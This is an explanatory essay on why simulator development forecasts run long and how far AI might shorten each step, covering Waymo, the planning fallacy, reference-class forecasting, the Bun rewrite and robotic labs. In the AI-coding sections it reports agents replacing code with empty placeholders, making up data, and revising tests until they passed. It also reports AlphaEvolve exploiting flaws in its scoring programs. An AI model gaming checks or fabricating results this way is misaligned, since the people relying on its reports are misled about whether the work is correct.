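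In his article, Lee accepted that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, and the evidence has since become stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes involving injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer such crashes. When it counted all crashes, it found 68% fewer overall but 4% more in Austin.

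These comparisons depend on estimates of how often people crash, which are uncertain because drivers don't report every minor collision. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics say that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with the average car on the road mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its rate is lower.

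Lee also wrote that Waymo did not offer driverless rides on freeways. Waymo began offering them in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo updated the software and started bringing the rides back in late July. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) says the update improved how the cars recognised construction zones and chose routes.

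Testing in simulation did not prevent a known failure from happening again. On 5 November 2026, about three months after the fix, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone in California. The state then banned the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Public reports don't show whether the simulator represented construction zones badly or the engineers failed to test the right cases.

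Lee's other example was that Waymo's cars had trouble following directions from police officers. Waymo now uses AI models trained on both images and text to help interpret hand signals. But on 6 November one of its cars tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Kelety reports no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incidents, so they don't contradict the crash statistics, but they support Lee's claim that the remaining difficulties occur mostly in unusual situations, where both simulated and real experience are limited.

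### What these fields have in common

Three conditions seem to matter most: people can check predictions often and with little effort, new cases resemble old ones, and designers can choose parts that behave predictably. No field in the table fully meets all three.

| Field | Time to check a prediction | Are new cases like old ones? | Can designers choose the parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Hours to days | Mostly | No |
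| Climate | Decades | Less and less | No |
| Chips | Months for a chip, much less for a part | Mostly, within the factory's rules | Yes |
| Drone racing | Seconds to minutes | Yes, on a fixed track | Partly |
| City driving | Seconds for common events, years for rare ones | Mostly, but with many exceptions | Only in the car |

A field's strength in one column can make up for its weakness in another. Meteorologists can't choose how air behaves, but they can correct their simulators every day. Chip designers wait months to test a complete chip, but they have already measured its parts. Waymo gets plenty of feedback about ordinary streets but very little about a particular kind of closed freeway lane.

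Forecasters can roughly estimate the first condition with the formula for gathering data, counting checks instead of measurements. Suppose engineers need 1,000 independent checks. They would finish in less than three years at one check a day, but would need 250 years at one every three months. Running 100 at a time would cut the 250 years to two and a half. Those 100 checks must also differ in the ways that future designs will, or the engineers will learn little more from them than from a single check.

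The second condition is the hardest for a radically new technology to meet, because it has no earlier versions to learn from. Its developers could still build it, as chip makers do, from parts they can make and measure in large numbers. They should then expect most of the remaining failures to come from interactions between the parts, which they can test only by putting some of the parts together.

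## Why estimates come out too short, and sometimes too long

Since the 1970s, people have forecast when simulators would be ready, so there is now a record to compare with the results. In the table, each period runs from the year of the forecast or the start of the project. A ratio above one means the work took longer than forecast.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken, or status in 2026 | Ratio |
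|---|---|---|---|
| Computers begin to replace wind tunnels (1975) | about 10 years | Roughly on time at cruise, incomplete elsewhere after 51 years | about 1, or over 5 |
| Simulating the larger eddies around a whole aircraft (1979) | 11 to 20 years | 42 years, for a wind-tunnel model | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| First ASCI weapons codes (1996) | 3.5 years | about 8 years | 2.3 |
| Simulating how proteins fold (1999) | 5 years | 12 years, for small proteins on a different computer | 2.4 |
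| Simulating the larger eddies around a whole airliner (2000) | 45 years | 21 years, for a wind-tunnel model | 0.5 |
| Simulating a human brain (2009) | 10 years | Not done after 17 years | over 1.7 |
| Preparing scientific codes for exascale computers (2016) | 10 years | about 7 years | 0.7 |

The median ratio is about two, but the ratios depend heavily on what counts as finished. For example, ASCI's first codes were years late, but the programme as a whole met its main goals roughly on time.

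### Causes of short estimates

A common mistake is to treat growth in computing power as growth in accuracy. Computing power has grown fairly steadily, so it is easy to work out when computers will be fast enough to run a given simulation. But faster computers can't remove the error that comes from an approximate formula, such as those used in averaged simulations of turbulence.

People also mistake a demonstration for a dependable tool, which has to work for other people on problems that nobody tried beforehand. A demonstration has to work only once, on a problem its developers chose, with the programmers on hand to fix the code. Four years after the 2021 simulation of a model airliner, engineers still did not use the method for general design work.

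Researchers solve the easiest cases first, so their early pace is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. If a team finishes a fifth of the work in ten years, the rest would take another forty at the same pace. It will take longer if the remaining work is harder, as it was for aircraft after simulation had succeeded for cruising flight.

A simulator can look nearly finished when people judge it by the data they used to tune it. Post and Votta warn that agreement with known results too often comes from such tuning. They mention a claim, later found wrong, that collapsing bubbles in a liquid had produced nuclear fusion. Simulations reproduced the result only because researchers assumed conditions far beyond what they could justify.

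Plans also tend to leave out the work of joining and validating a simulator's parts, as happened with the weapons project Finch. That work comes last, so the omission becomes obvious only when little time remains.

Competition for funding also makes the winning estimates too short, even when every team is honest. Suppose a simulator will really take eight years, and five teams make independent estimates that are equally likely to fall anywhere between four and twelve. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the five will average about 5.3 years. A funder that always picks the lowest will therefore see its projects take about 50% longer than promised. Some planners also deliberately give low estimates. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, blames inaccurate forecasts for large projects on both optimism and "strategic misrepresentation". The Human Brain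 Project won its funding with a whole-brain simulation among its central aims, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of such a promise the planners believe.

### The planning fallacy

Psychologists find the same bias in people who have nothing to sell. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have often missed earlier schedules. They argued that planners think through the steps of their own project and ignore how long similar projects took. A builder may correctly judge that a strike, a late delivery and a month of storms are each unlikely, but overlook how likely it is that something will go wrong. With ten independent risks of 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. Safety margins are rarely large enough, because people stay too close to their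 first estimate.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Only 30% finished by their predicted date. They also gave a date for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date. The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

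The students who predicted longer times for their theses usually took longer (the correlation was 0.77), so estimates that are all too short can still show which of two projects will finish first.

In another experiment, 123 students predicted when they would complete a one-hour computer assignment that was due in one or two weeks. Students without instructions on how to predict estimated 5.5 days and took 6.8. Remembering past assignments barely helped a second group, who predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. This exercise removed the bias because overestimates balanced underestimates, but individual predictions in all three groups were still wrong by about two days on average.

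Kahneman fell for the planning fallacy himself. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) retells his story of planning a textbook, which he and several colleagues agreed would take about two years. When Kahneman asked one of them, who had experience with textbooks, about similar projects, he could not recall any that had taken less than seven years. About 40% of such projects had never been finished. The group carried on anyway, and the book took eight years.

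People also give ranges that are too narrow. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people chose ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did not make this mistake, probably because they learned every day how accurate they had been. Someone forecasting a new kind of simulator gets almost no such feedback.

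### Overruns in large projects

Large projects often overrun, though less uniformly than their reputation suggests. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that nine in ten of 258 transport projects in 20 countries cost more than planned. Writing a simulator is more like an IT project. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. The median project cost about what its planners had estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate because a minority ran far over budget.

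Above twice the estimate, the overruns followed a power law, in which the share of projects whose cost exceeds x times the estimate falls in proportion to x<sup>−1.3</sup>. Of the projects that cost at least twice their estimate, about 41% therefore cost at least four times the estimate and 5% at least twenty times. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this happens because IT systems have many parts that depend on one another, so one fault can set off a chain of others. That would apply to coupled simulators too, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the idea with a computer model, not by tracing faults in real projects. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 types of project and finds that IT has the greatest risk of extreme overruns.

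Most of these data concern cost, and a project can go far over budget without being very late. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) found that the typical project in a sample of 1,355 public IT projects took 24% longer than planned. Among the 18% that went more than 25% over budget, the typical delay was 41%. Delays were somewhat worse in an earlier sample, described in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), and averaged almost 70% in the worst sixth of projects. All of these delays are smaller than those in the simulation projects, which typically took twice as long as forecast. The simulators may have been harder to build than ordinary business software, or the sample of simulators may contain too many failures.

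### Reference-class forecasting

A reference class is a set of comparable past projects whose outcomes forecasters use to predict a new one. Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps for doing this and used the sales of a new book as an example:

1. Choose the class. A publisher might use earlier books on the same topic.
2. Find out how outcomes in that class varied. Suppose these books sold 4,000 copies on average.
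3. Make an ordinary estimate from the details of the case. The editor likes the manuscript and expects it to sell 12,000.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). An editor who can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time scores about 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1).
5. Move the estimate towards the class average. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

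Projects in different fields are hard to compare in years or dollars, so Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing percentage overruns. The ratios in the table serve the same purpose. Suppose a team expects to build a simulator in five years, a ratio of 1. If the class average is 2 and the team's judgement scores 0.4, the corrected ratio is 2 + 0.4 × (1 − 2) = 1.6, and the forecast becomes eight years. In the earlier example of 40 three-month test cycles, a simulator had to take less than nine years to save any time. The corrected forecast is still within that limit, but the class average would give ten years, which is over it.

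Past outcomes include the effects of strikes, lost staff and rare disasters, so a forecaster who works from them doesn't have to think of every risk. APM's *How can project managers reduce risk in an uncertain world* presents this as a way to allow for "unknown unknowns". According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the method also helps whether the original estimate was too low by accident or on purpose. The paper describes its first practical use, in 2004, when reviewers compared the estimated cost of a tram line in Edinburgh with the results of 46 rail projects and raised the estimate.

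Planners can make the result too optimistic again by adjusting it for the special features of their project. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns against making such adjustments without objective evidence. One of its examples is the tram's procurement strategy, which planners expected to reduce risk although it was untested. Shortening an estimate to account for better programmers or tools would need objective evidence too.

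*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, goes further and advises people to ask how long similar projects took and ignore everything special about their own. That advice is too strong, because the details of a case contain information. The students with the computer assignment usually finished their work about a day before the deadline, but Buehler and colleagues note that if the students had predicted the same for this assignment, they would have been far too pessimistic on average. This is why the five-step method keeps part of the original estimate.

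Planners often object that their project is unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate their project's uniqueness from one to ten. On average, projects rated ten had cost overruns about 45 percentage points higher than those rated one. The researchers attribute this difference to a bias that stops managers from learning from others, but the unusual projects may have been harder. The researchers found no link between uniqueness and lateness in the 108 projects with schedule data.

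When a project really has no precedent, planners can still use easier projects to set a minimum estimate. Flyvbjerg (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, recalls a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations. The official proposed using overruns from roads, bridges and railways as a minimum and raising the estimate as the country gained experience. Someone planning a new simulator could likewise start from the 24% delay of ordinary IT projects and assume the real delay will be longer.

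### How far to trust the table

Seven forecasts are a small sample, and two of them share an outcome. Most of the cases come from public programmes, which announce dates and publish reviews, while companies rarely reveal their simulators' schedules. Some of the cases are also famous partly because they failed. If half of all forecasts turned out too short, and historians were three times as likely to write about those, three-quarters of the published forecasts would be too short.

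Lack of money explains some of the delays. The Human Brain Project spent only about 60% of the sum first announced. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that about half of public IT projects had recently lost an average of 75% of their budgets. A forecaster who wants a calendar date should allow for such cuts, but the cuts are not evidence of how difficult the technical work is.

Other gaps in the data make the record look better than it should. Two of the six ASCI codes that Post and Votta followed never succeeded, so they have no ratio. The large IT study left out cancelled projects. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached shared their data, and those 29 were probably better managed than most.

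This evidence is enough to reject a schedule that leaves no room for delay, but not to establish two as the right multiplier. If a team has a known method and steady funding, 1.2 to 2.5 times its own estimate seems reasonable, with a small chance of a far longer overrun. The correction also works only on an estimate built up from the work required. Cotra's "a year or two" did not come from a list of tasks, so doubling it would just produce another guess. A history of missed dates is also not evidence that a simulator is impossible.

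### When estimates are too long

Two of the table's forecasts were too long. The exascale teams had a head start because many of them began with existing codes. The 2000 forecast for a whole airliner assumed far more grid points than researchers needed to get useful results, although they solved an easier version of the problem.

Protein structure is missing from the table because the forecast was only implicit. Anyone who extended the slow progress of the CASP contests before 2016 would not have expected AlphaFold's results by 2020. People who calculated how much computing it would take to simulate folding were probably right, but AlphaFold didn't need to simulate it.

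In both cases, a new method bypassed the route forecasters had assumed. Adding up the time for each step of a known route gives the time for that route only. The technology will arrive sooner if anyone finds a shorter one. Suppose the known route takes 40 years, and each year there is a 3% chance of someone discovering a much faster method. The chance of a discovery within the first 20 years is 46% (1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>). Nobody knows the real yearly chance for any particular simulator.

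Outsiders may be especially prone to overestimating how long work will take. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long other students would take to finish the computer assignment, the observers guessed too high. They paid more attention to the students' past record than the students did, and knew less about their plans. A sceptic who looks only at fifty years of missed dates may overestimate for similar reasons.

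A shortcut may also solve a smaller problem than the one people set out to solve. Biologists who only needed a protein's shape could use AlphaFold right away, but those who wanted to know how a chain folds still had to run the slow simulations.

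## How far AI could shorten each step

AI might make programming many times faster, but a simulator also depends on slower steps, such as measurement. A forecaster who knows how a project's time used to divide between its steps can estimate the new total:

new time = old time × (f<sub>1</sub>/s<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>/s<sub>2</sub> + …)

The new development time is the old time multiplied by the sum of f/s over all steps, where f is a step's share of the old time and s is how many times faster the step has become. Suppose a simulator used to take eight years, with 40% of the time spent on coding and 60% on measurement and validation. If AI makes coding 20 times faster and everything else 1.5 times faster, the new time is 8 × (0.4/20 + 0.6/1.5), or about 3.4 years. Coding accounts for only about two months of that, so making it instantaneous would save little more.

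Running experiments in parallel would save much more. Suppose ten laboratories could split 3.6 of the 4.8 years of measurement and validation between them, while the experiments in the other 1.2 years must be done one after another. The table adds one change at a time.

| What changes | Coding (years) | Measurement and validation (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
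| Coding becomes 20 times faster | 0.16 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Experiments also become 1.5 times faster | 0.16 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Ten laboratories also share the experiments that can run in parallel | 0.16 | 1.04 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the experiments that must follow one another take up two-thirds of the time.

The formula assumes a fixed list of steps done in sequence. If the team had coded and measured at the same time, the project would have taken 4.8 years, and faster coding alone would have saved no time. AI can also change which steps are needed. For example, AlphaFold removed the need to simulate folding, and AI-written code creates extra checking work.

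### Writing the code

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using an unreleased Anthropic model to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner, who created it, thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, AI made the work about 33 times faster. But the year is only his guess, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model.

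Sumner spent three hours settling the rules for translation and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. About 64 copies of the model then worked at once. After one copy translated a piece of code, two others looked for mistakes, under instructions to assume the code was wrong. The first complete draft did not work at all. At one stage, some copies replaced code that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, and Sumner had to change their instructions.

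Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that let the same tests run on both the old and new versions. The AI fixed failures until the new version passed every test, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, mostly where code that looked the same in both languages behaved differently.

The Bun team's announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), dates the first stable release to 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner accepted the new code. Counting up to that release, the project was only about three times faster than Sumner estimated engineers would be. This slightly understates the speedup, because the release included many new features and a translation by hand would have needed checking too.

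Some programmers thought the AI's work on Bun was easy because the AI could compare its results with the old version. The software developer Paul Dix thinks this undersells the achievement (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argues that AI can refine very complicated software until it works, provided that people direct it properly and build a way to verify the software. For a new simulator, however, building a way to verify it may be most of the work. Bun's developers could find the right answer to a test by running the old version, but engineers simulating a new machine may have to build the machine to find out what it does.

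AI can write scientific code quickly when a trusted program already exists. Anthropic had its Claude model write a program that calculates how matter and radiation behaved in the early universe. After several days, the program's results agreed to within 1% with those of CLASS, an established program, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing*. Anthropic says that comparable programs typically took researchers months to years. The parts of this calculation depend closely on one another, so a small early error affects everything that follows, as in the coupled weapons codes. But Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this kind of task because its scope and success criteria are clear.

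In ordinary software development, AI speeds up writing code much more than it speeds up releasing products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Developers who adopted every generation of AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, but released only 1.3 times as many finished versions. The researchers attribute the gap to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases.

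The researchers estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simple model with that elasticity, where code and human effort start out equally important, even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. The speed-up formula gives a larger gain. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, output doubles, on the assumption that people can spend all the time they save on the remaining steps. The developers in the study chose whether to use AI, and the researchers warn that their figures may not apply outside software.

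*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year, and did so in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with experience. Each reviewer had twice as many changes to check, and people increasingly approved changes without comment, although developers didn't have to undo changes any more often than before. The gain barely appeared in the company's older code, which is a bad sign for simulation, where many important programs are decades old.

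Agents are also getting better at running existing simulators. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) found that language models did far worse at setting up real flow simulations than at answering graduate-level questions about the subject. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, gave an agent nine tasks that resembled the tutorials for OpenFOAM, a free flow simulator. It completed four by default and all nine once the researchers told it to start from the closest tutorial. Four other tasks required a new grid around an obstacle. One model left out the obstacle in two of them, while a stronger model, GPT-5.2, completed all four. These four tasks simulated two-dimensional flows past single objects, which are much simpler than the flow around an aircraft.

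Simulations written by AI can also run to the end while solving the wrong equations, as shown in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), which presents 220 test cases. Sometimes each part is valid but the parts don't make physical sense together, according to *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), which recommends using ordinary, predictable code for as much of the construction and checking as possible. In *PRBench* (2026), agents trying to reproduce the results of physics papers almost never traced a strange result back to its cause. They usually accepted it, and in the worst cases made up data.

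Asking an agent to test its own code is of limited help. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined programs for finite element analysis, which predicts how an object responds to forces by dividing it into small pieces. The researchers classified the reasons agents had failed to notice that their programs were wrong. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the calculation used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. In one case, the agent revised its tests until they passed without changing the program, which then failed three of the five benchmark checks.

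A twentyfold speed-up seems realistic for rewriting an existing simulator. For a simulator of something new, AI can write the first version just as quickly, but the team would then need a separately written program or real measurements to find the errors.

### Better algorithms

AI can also shorten the computation by finding better algorithms. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which has a language model suggest changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method of the same kind, based on work from 1969, needed 49. Mathematicians can check this exactly with algebra. The saving is small even on grids with 4,096 rows, where a program can apply the method six times over and remove about 12% of the multiplications.

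AlphaEvolve also made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. By the speed-up formula, that calculation had originally taken only about 5% of the training time.

In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported testing AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on some. It was also very good at finding flaws in the scoring programs, for example by exploiting the small numerical errors they tolerated. An AI searching for the best design in an imperfect simulator could likewise choose one that works only because of a mistake in the simulator. The harder it searches, the more likely this becomes, so a faster search may require more physical tests to check the designs it chooses.

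Other mathematical results are harder to confirm. In September 2025 Yongji Wang and colleagues used neural networks to search simplified fluid equations for solutions in which some quantity becomes infinite. They found extremely precise approximations, but mathematicians still had to prove that exact solutions existed. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This is very strong verification, but it can't replace validation, because a correct theorem about an equation doesn't show that the equation describes a real wing.

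For now, surrogate models, such as machine-learned potentials and AI weather models, save the most computation. They can require thousands of times less computation than the simulators they imitate.

### Chips designed for AI

The boom in AI chips will help some simulations much more than others. Many simulators rely on double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, while AI models work well with far fewer. Coleman and colleagues warn that AI now drives the development of graphics processors, and that future ones may not be efficient at double-precision arithmetic.

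Half-precision arithmetic keeps about three digits, so 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048. A simulator that adds a small change at every time step could run for a million steps without its values changing. Chemistry also needs many digits. The total energy of a benzene molecule is about 146,000 kcal/mol, so an error below 1 kcal/mol requires at least six correct digits, and rounding errors can build up over a long calculation.

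Chip makers have already started making this trade. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, does double-precision arithmetic about 30 times more slowly than its predecessor, the B200. A forecaster who counts AI chips could therefore greatly overestimate the computing power available for some kinds of simulation.

Programmers can partly work around the problem. In 2021, ECMWF switched its physics-based weather forecasts to single precision, which keeps about seven digits, and cut their computing time by about 40%. Software can also combine several low-precision multiplications into one precise result. But programmers have to find out which parts of each simulator remain accurate enough with fewer digits, and then verify the code again. AI could do much of that work, since it can check the new version's results against the old version's.

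### Faster experiments

Robots can already run some experiments much faster than people. In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that did 688 experiments in eight days to search for catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It chose later experiments based on the results of earlier ones, and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with.

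In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of making one protein by about 40%, although people still prepared and loaded the materials.

A better measurement method can help as much as more robots. Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University runs chemical reactions in a stream of liquid. The group used to wait for each reaction to settle before measuring it, which could take up to an hour. In 2025 it reported that varying the mixture continuously and measuring it every half second produced at least ten times as much data.

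More experiments don't always bring much progress. A robot at Boston University printed and crushed over 25,000 plastic structures to find one that absorbs as much energy as possible. This raised the record efficiency from 71% to 75%.

AI can also analyse the results faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude processed two sets of raw laboratory data in 23 and 19 minutes. Claude put the purity of a sample at 96.4%, compared with 96.33% from the laboratory that did the tests.

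Faster preparation and analysis save little if the experiment itself is slow. Suppose a battery test takes 14 days to prepare, 180 days of repeated charging and 6 days to analyse. If robots prepare the battery ten times faster and AI analyses the results instantly, the test still takes about 181 days, down from 200. To shorten it much further, researchers must predict how long a battery will last without waiting for it to wear out.

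Researchers have had some success using AI to shorten battery lifetime tests, which had seemed impossible to speed up. In 2019 Kristen Severson and colleagues showed that a statistical model could predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charging cycles, with an average error of about 9%. Peter Attia and colleagues then used early prediction to search 224 fast-charging methods for the best ones. The search took 16 days, about 30 times faster than testing every method to the end, which would have taken more than 500 days. But the model was trained on batteries that researchers had already run until they wore out, so it would be much less reliable for a new kind of battery that fails in a different way.

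### When thinking can replace tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI, expect it to find many shortcuts like this. In an online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept the logic of the speed-up formula. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse shortens the trip only to 1.2 hours, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. But they think this makes the problem look worse than it is, because better thinking also shortens the steps that seem fixed. A very capable AI could:

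- notice that existing observations already contain the answer;
- find a faster test, or run many quick but less reliable tests in parallel;
- test several things at once and untangle the results afterwards;
- build tools that speed up experiments, such as a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug the AI wants to try;
- design a machine that will work under any of the ten likeliest answers, and skip the test.

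An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person could do the equivalent of 27 years of thinking during a one-day experiment, so it would have plenty of time to look for these shortcuts.

Choosing tests well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations for a result. Checking them one at a time could take 999 tests, but if each test rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough, and researchers might be able to run all ten at once. No amount of thought can guarantee an answer from fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, though, unless some of the explanations conflict with existing data.

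The strength of the argument therefore depends on what is already in the data. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say it took eight years for the theory to be tested on new data, from astronomers' measurements of the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse, but that careful thinkers could already tell it was right. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the correct amount of bending. He corrected this in 1915 by developing the theory further, before anyone had measured the effect, which strengthens their example further.

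Einstein could check his theory against Mercury only because astronomers had tracked the planet for generations. Less informative data would not have been enough. In 2023 the pseudonymous physicist titotal examined Yudkowsky's old claim that a superintelligence could come up with general relativity from a few frames of video of a falling apple. Near the Earth's surface, the theory's predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a nanometre, far too small for an ordinary camera to record. An AI might still think of general relativity, but it could not tell from the video which theory was right.

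The same problem arises with simulators. A more intelligent reader of the genome might have guessed that the bacterium modelled in the first whole-cell simulator could survive without the gene *lpdA*. Better reasoning would have helped much less in predicting how plutonium ages, because some effects appeared only in later measurements. AlphaFold supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument much better, because the data it needed had probably been available for years.

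Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project. People expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. The project shows how much researchers can speed up a slow measurement when they work on it directly, but they still had to read the DNA, so it isn't evidence that thinking can replace the measurement.

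Designing for several possible answers is most practical when there are only a few. Before the GPS navigation system, some people doubted that clocks in orbit would run fast by the amount Einstein's theory predicted. In 1977, engineers launched a test satellite with a correction they could switch on from the ground, and they switched it on after measuring the clock for about 20 days. This approach becomes much harder with more unknowns. If a machine depends on 20 independent unknowns, and the designers can be 90% sure of allowing for the right answer to each one, the chance that they have covered all 20 is only 12% (0.9<sup>20</sup>).

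Forecasters can apply titotal's test to each unknown on their list by asking whether a different answer would have changed any existing measurement. If so, a capable AI might be able to work out the answer from old data, although published data are often incomplete because scientists rarely report failed experiments. If not, someone will have to make a new measurement, and the forecast should include the time that takes.

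## A worked estimate for molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is one of the inventions that Cotra expects within a year or two of superhuman AI. Some physicists and engineers who have studied the idea closely expect it to take decades. Both sides argue mostly without numbers, but the total time depends on only a few inputs, so we can work out what each side has to assume.

### What Drexler proposed

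In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random and react wherever they can. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) explored a different method, mechanosynthesis, in which a tool holds a reactive molecule against a chosen spot until a bond forms. A machine that repeated this step could in principle build stiff, diamond-like objects a few atoms at a time. One of Drexler's designs is a set of gears with about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as a molecule of haemoglobin.

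Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse, as he had recommended for proteins. For example, he described computers made of tiny sliding rods because, in 1992, their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electrical circuits of the same size. His calculations mostly concern what finished machines could do, so they are much less useful for estimating how long it would take to build the first one.

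The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group formed in the early 2000s, proposed a factory that might fit on a desk. It would turn simple fuels such as natural gas or propane into large products with every atom in its intended place.

Such a factory would need an enormous number of tools. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, and one tool placing a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble one. Supporters hope that early factories could build more factories. If each factory could copy itself every hour, one factory would become more than a trillion after 40 hours.

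Each tool would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the 3,500-atom gear takes one operation per atom. If 99.9% of operations work, only 3% of the gears will be perfect. If 99.99% work, 70% will be perfect. A machine that could detect and fix its own mistakes could use less reliable tools, but someone would have to develop that ability too.

### What laboratories have achieved

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, both theorists, were the main figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration. Its plan had four stages: placing atoms on diamond, building complex structures that way, running many tools in parallel, and building a factory. According to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), the group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. It had less money than it wanted, and nearly all its published work was theory or simulation.

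One of its papers simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. DFT predicted that the pair would bond to the surface easily, but that pulling the tool away would take about 5 electronvolts (115 kcal/mol) and the carbon would tend to come away with it. In molecular dynamics simulations, the better of two versions left the carbon behind only one time in five. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. Nobody had placed carbon on diamond this way, so there was no measurement to check the simulations against.

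Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly criticised the proposals, led the only team of experimenters. The project started in 2008, and his group gave up on diamond after about ten months with only a few poor images of the surface. The difficulty was keeping the right arrangement of atoms at the end of the microscope's sharp tip. On silicon, experimenters can usually restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. On diamond, they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The group had more success after moving to silicon, where it used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

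Lee described this kind of problem with rockets. The theorists had simulated the tool's chemistry in detail, but the project stalled because it was hard to see the surface.

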